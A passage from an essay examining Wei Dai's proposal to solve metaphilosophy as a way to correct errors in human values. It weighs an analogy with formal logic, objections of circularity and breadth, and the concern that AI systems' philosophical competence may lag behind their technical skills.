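Dai proposes solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it can make progress. People could then use the solution to find and repair the adversarial examples in their values and to extend those values correctly to unfamiliar situations. Dai accepts that all five premises are currently true. If the project succeeded, people could correct the errors, so premise 5 would no longer be fatal. Premise 3 would also weaken, because a sound method of extending values would give developers the rule Dai says they lack for carrying labels to new cases.

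Mathematicians long judged a proof by whether it convinced other mathematicians, who could be careless or overawed. From the late nineteenth century, logicians turned much of that judgement into explicit rules, and a computer can now check a formal proof line by line, regardless of its style. A comparable account of good reasoning about values might let a program detect when an argument for the care-home plan depends on the order of the pages, or changes the meaning of "person" halfway through.

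The comparison with logic is limited because a proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its axioms but doesn't choose the axioms. Two people who weigh loneliness and injury differently could both give logically valid arguments. A solution to metaphilosophy would also have to address such starting points, or explain why nothing more can be said about them.

One commenter under Davis's essay objected that the problem looks unsolvable because it is circular. To choose a method for deciding what is good, people already need some idea of the results they want, and the question "what is good?" itself assumes certain concepts. If Dai is right about human error, the problem is worse, because people would have to judge accounts of good reasoning using the same flawed reasoning the accounts are supposed to correct. An argument clever enough to mislead them about values might also mislead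 them about reasoning.

Circularity of this kind doesn't always prevent progress. Gottlob Frege's system of logic contained a contradiction, which Bertrand Russell found using ordinary informal reasoning. Logicians then repaired the system, although they had no infallible method to start from. People can also prefer one method of reflection to another without knowing where either will lead, for instance because it gives the same answer whichever essay they read first. But mistaken values can be consistent, so people may not get a warning as clear as a contradiction.

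A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, another of Dai's essays, complained that the concept is "hopelessly broad", since anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up at metaphilosophy. This is a fair criticism of the proposal as a research plan. Nobody has stated what a solution to metaphilosophy would have to contain or how to recognise one, whereas Taylor's quantilizer has a definition, a theorem and three experiments. Narrower versions seem possible. For instance, researchers could study which kinds of discussion lead people to drop judgements that depend on wording, though this would cover only a small part of what Dai wants.

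Time is another difficulty. *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Forethought's interview with Dai, discusses whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. It plausibly would lag, because developers can train a system on mathematics by checking its proofs, but to train it on philosophy they have to ask somebody whether its arguments are good, which gives them another human rating.

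There may also be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. A commenter in one discussion of Dai's work took this possibility as a reason to start sooner. A sufficiently capable AI system might discover the right method if one exists, but otherwise people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing such questions to systems that can out-argue them.
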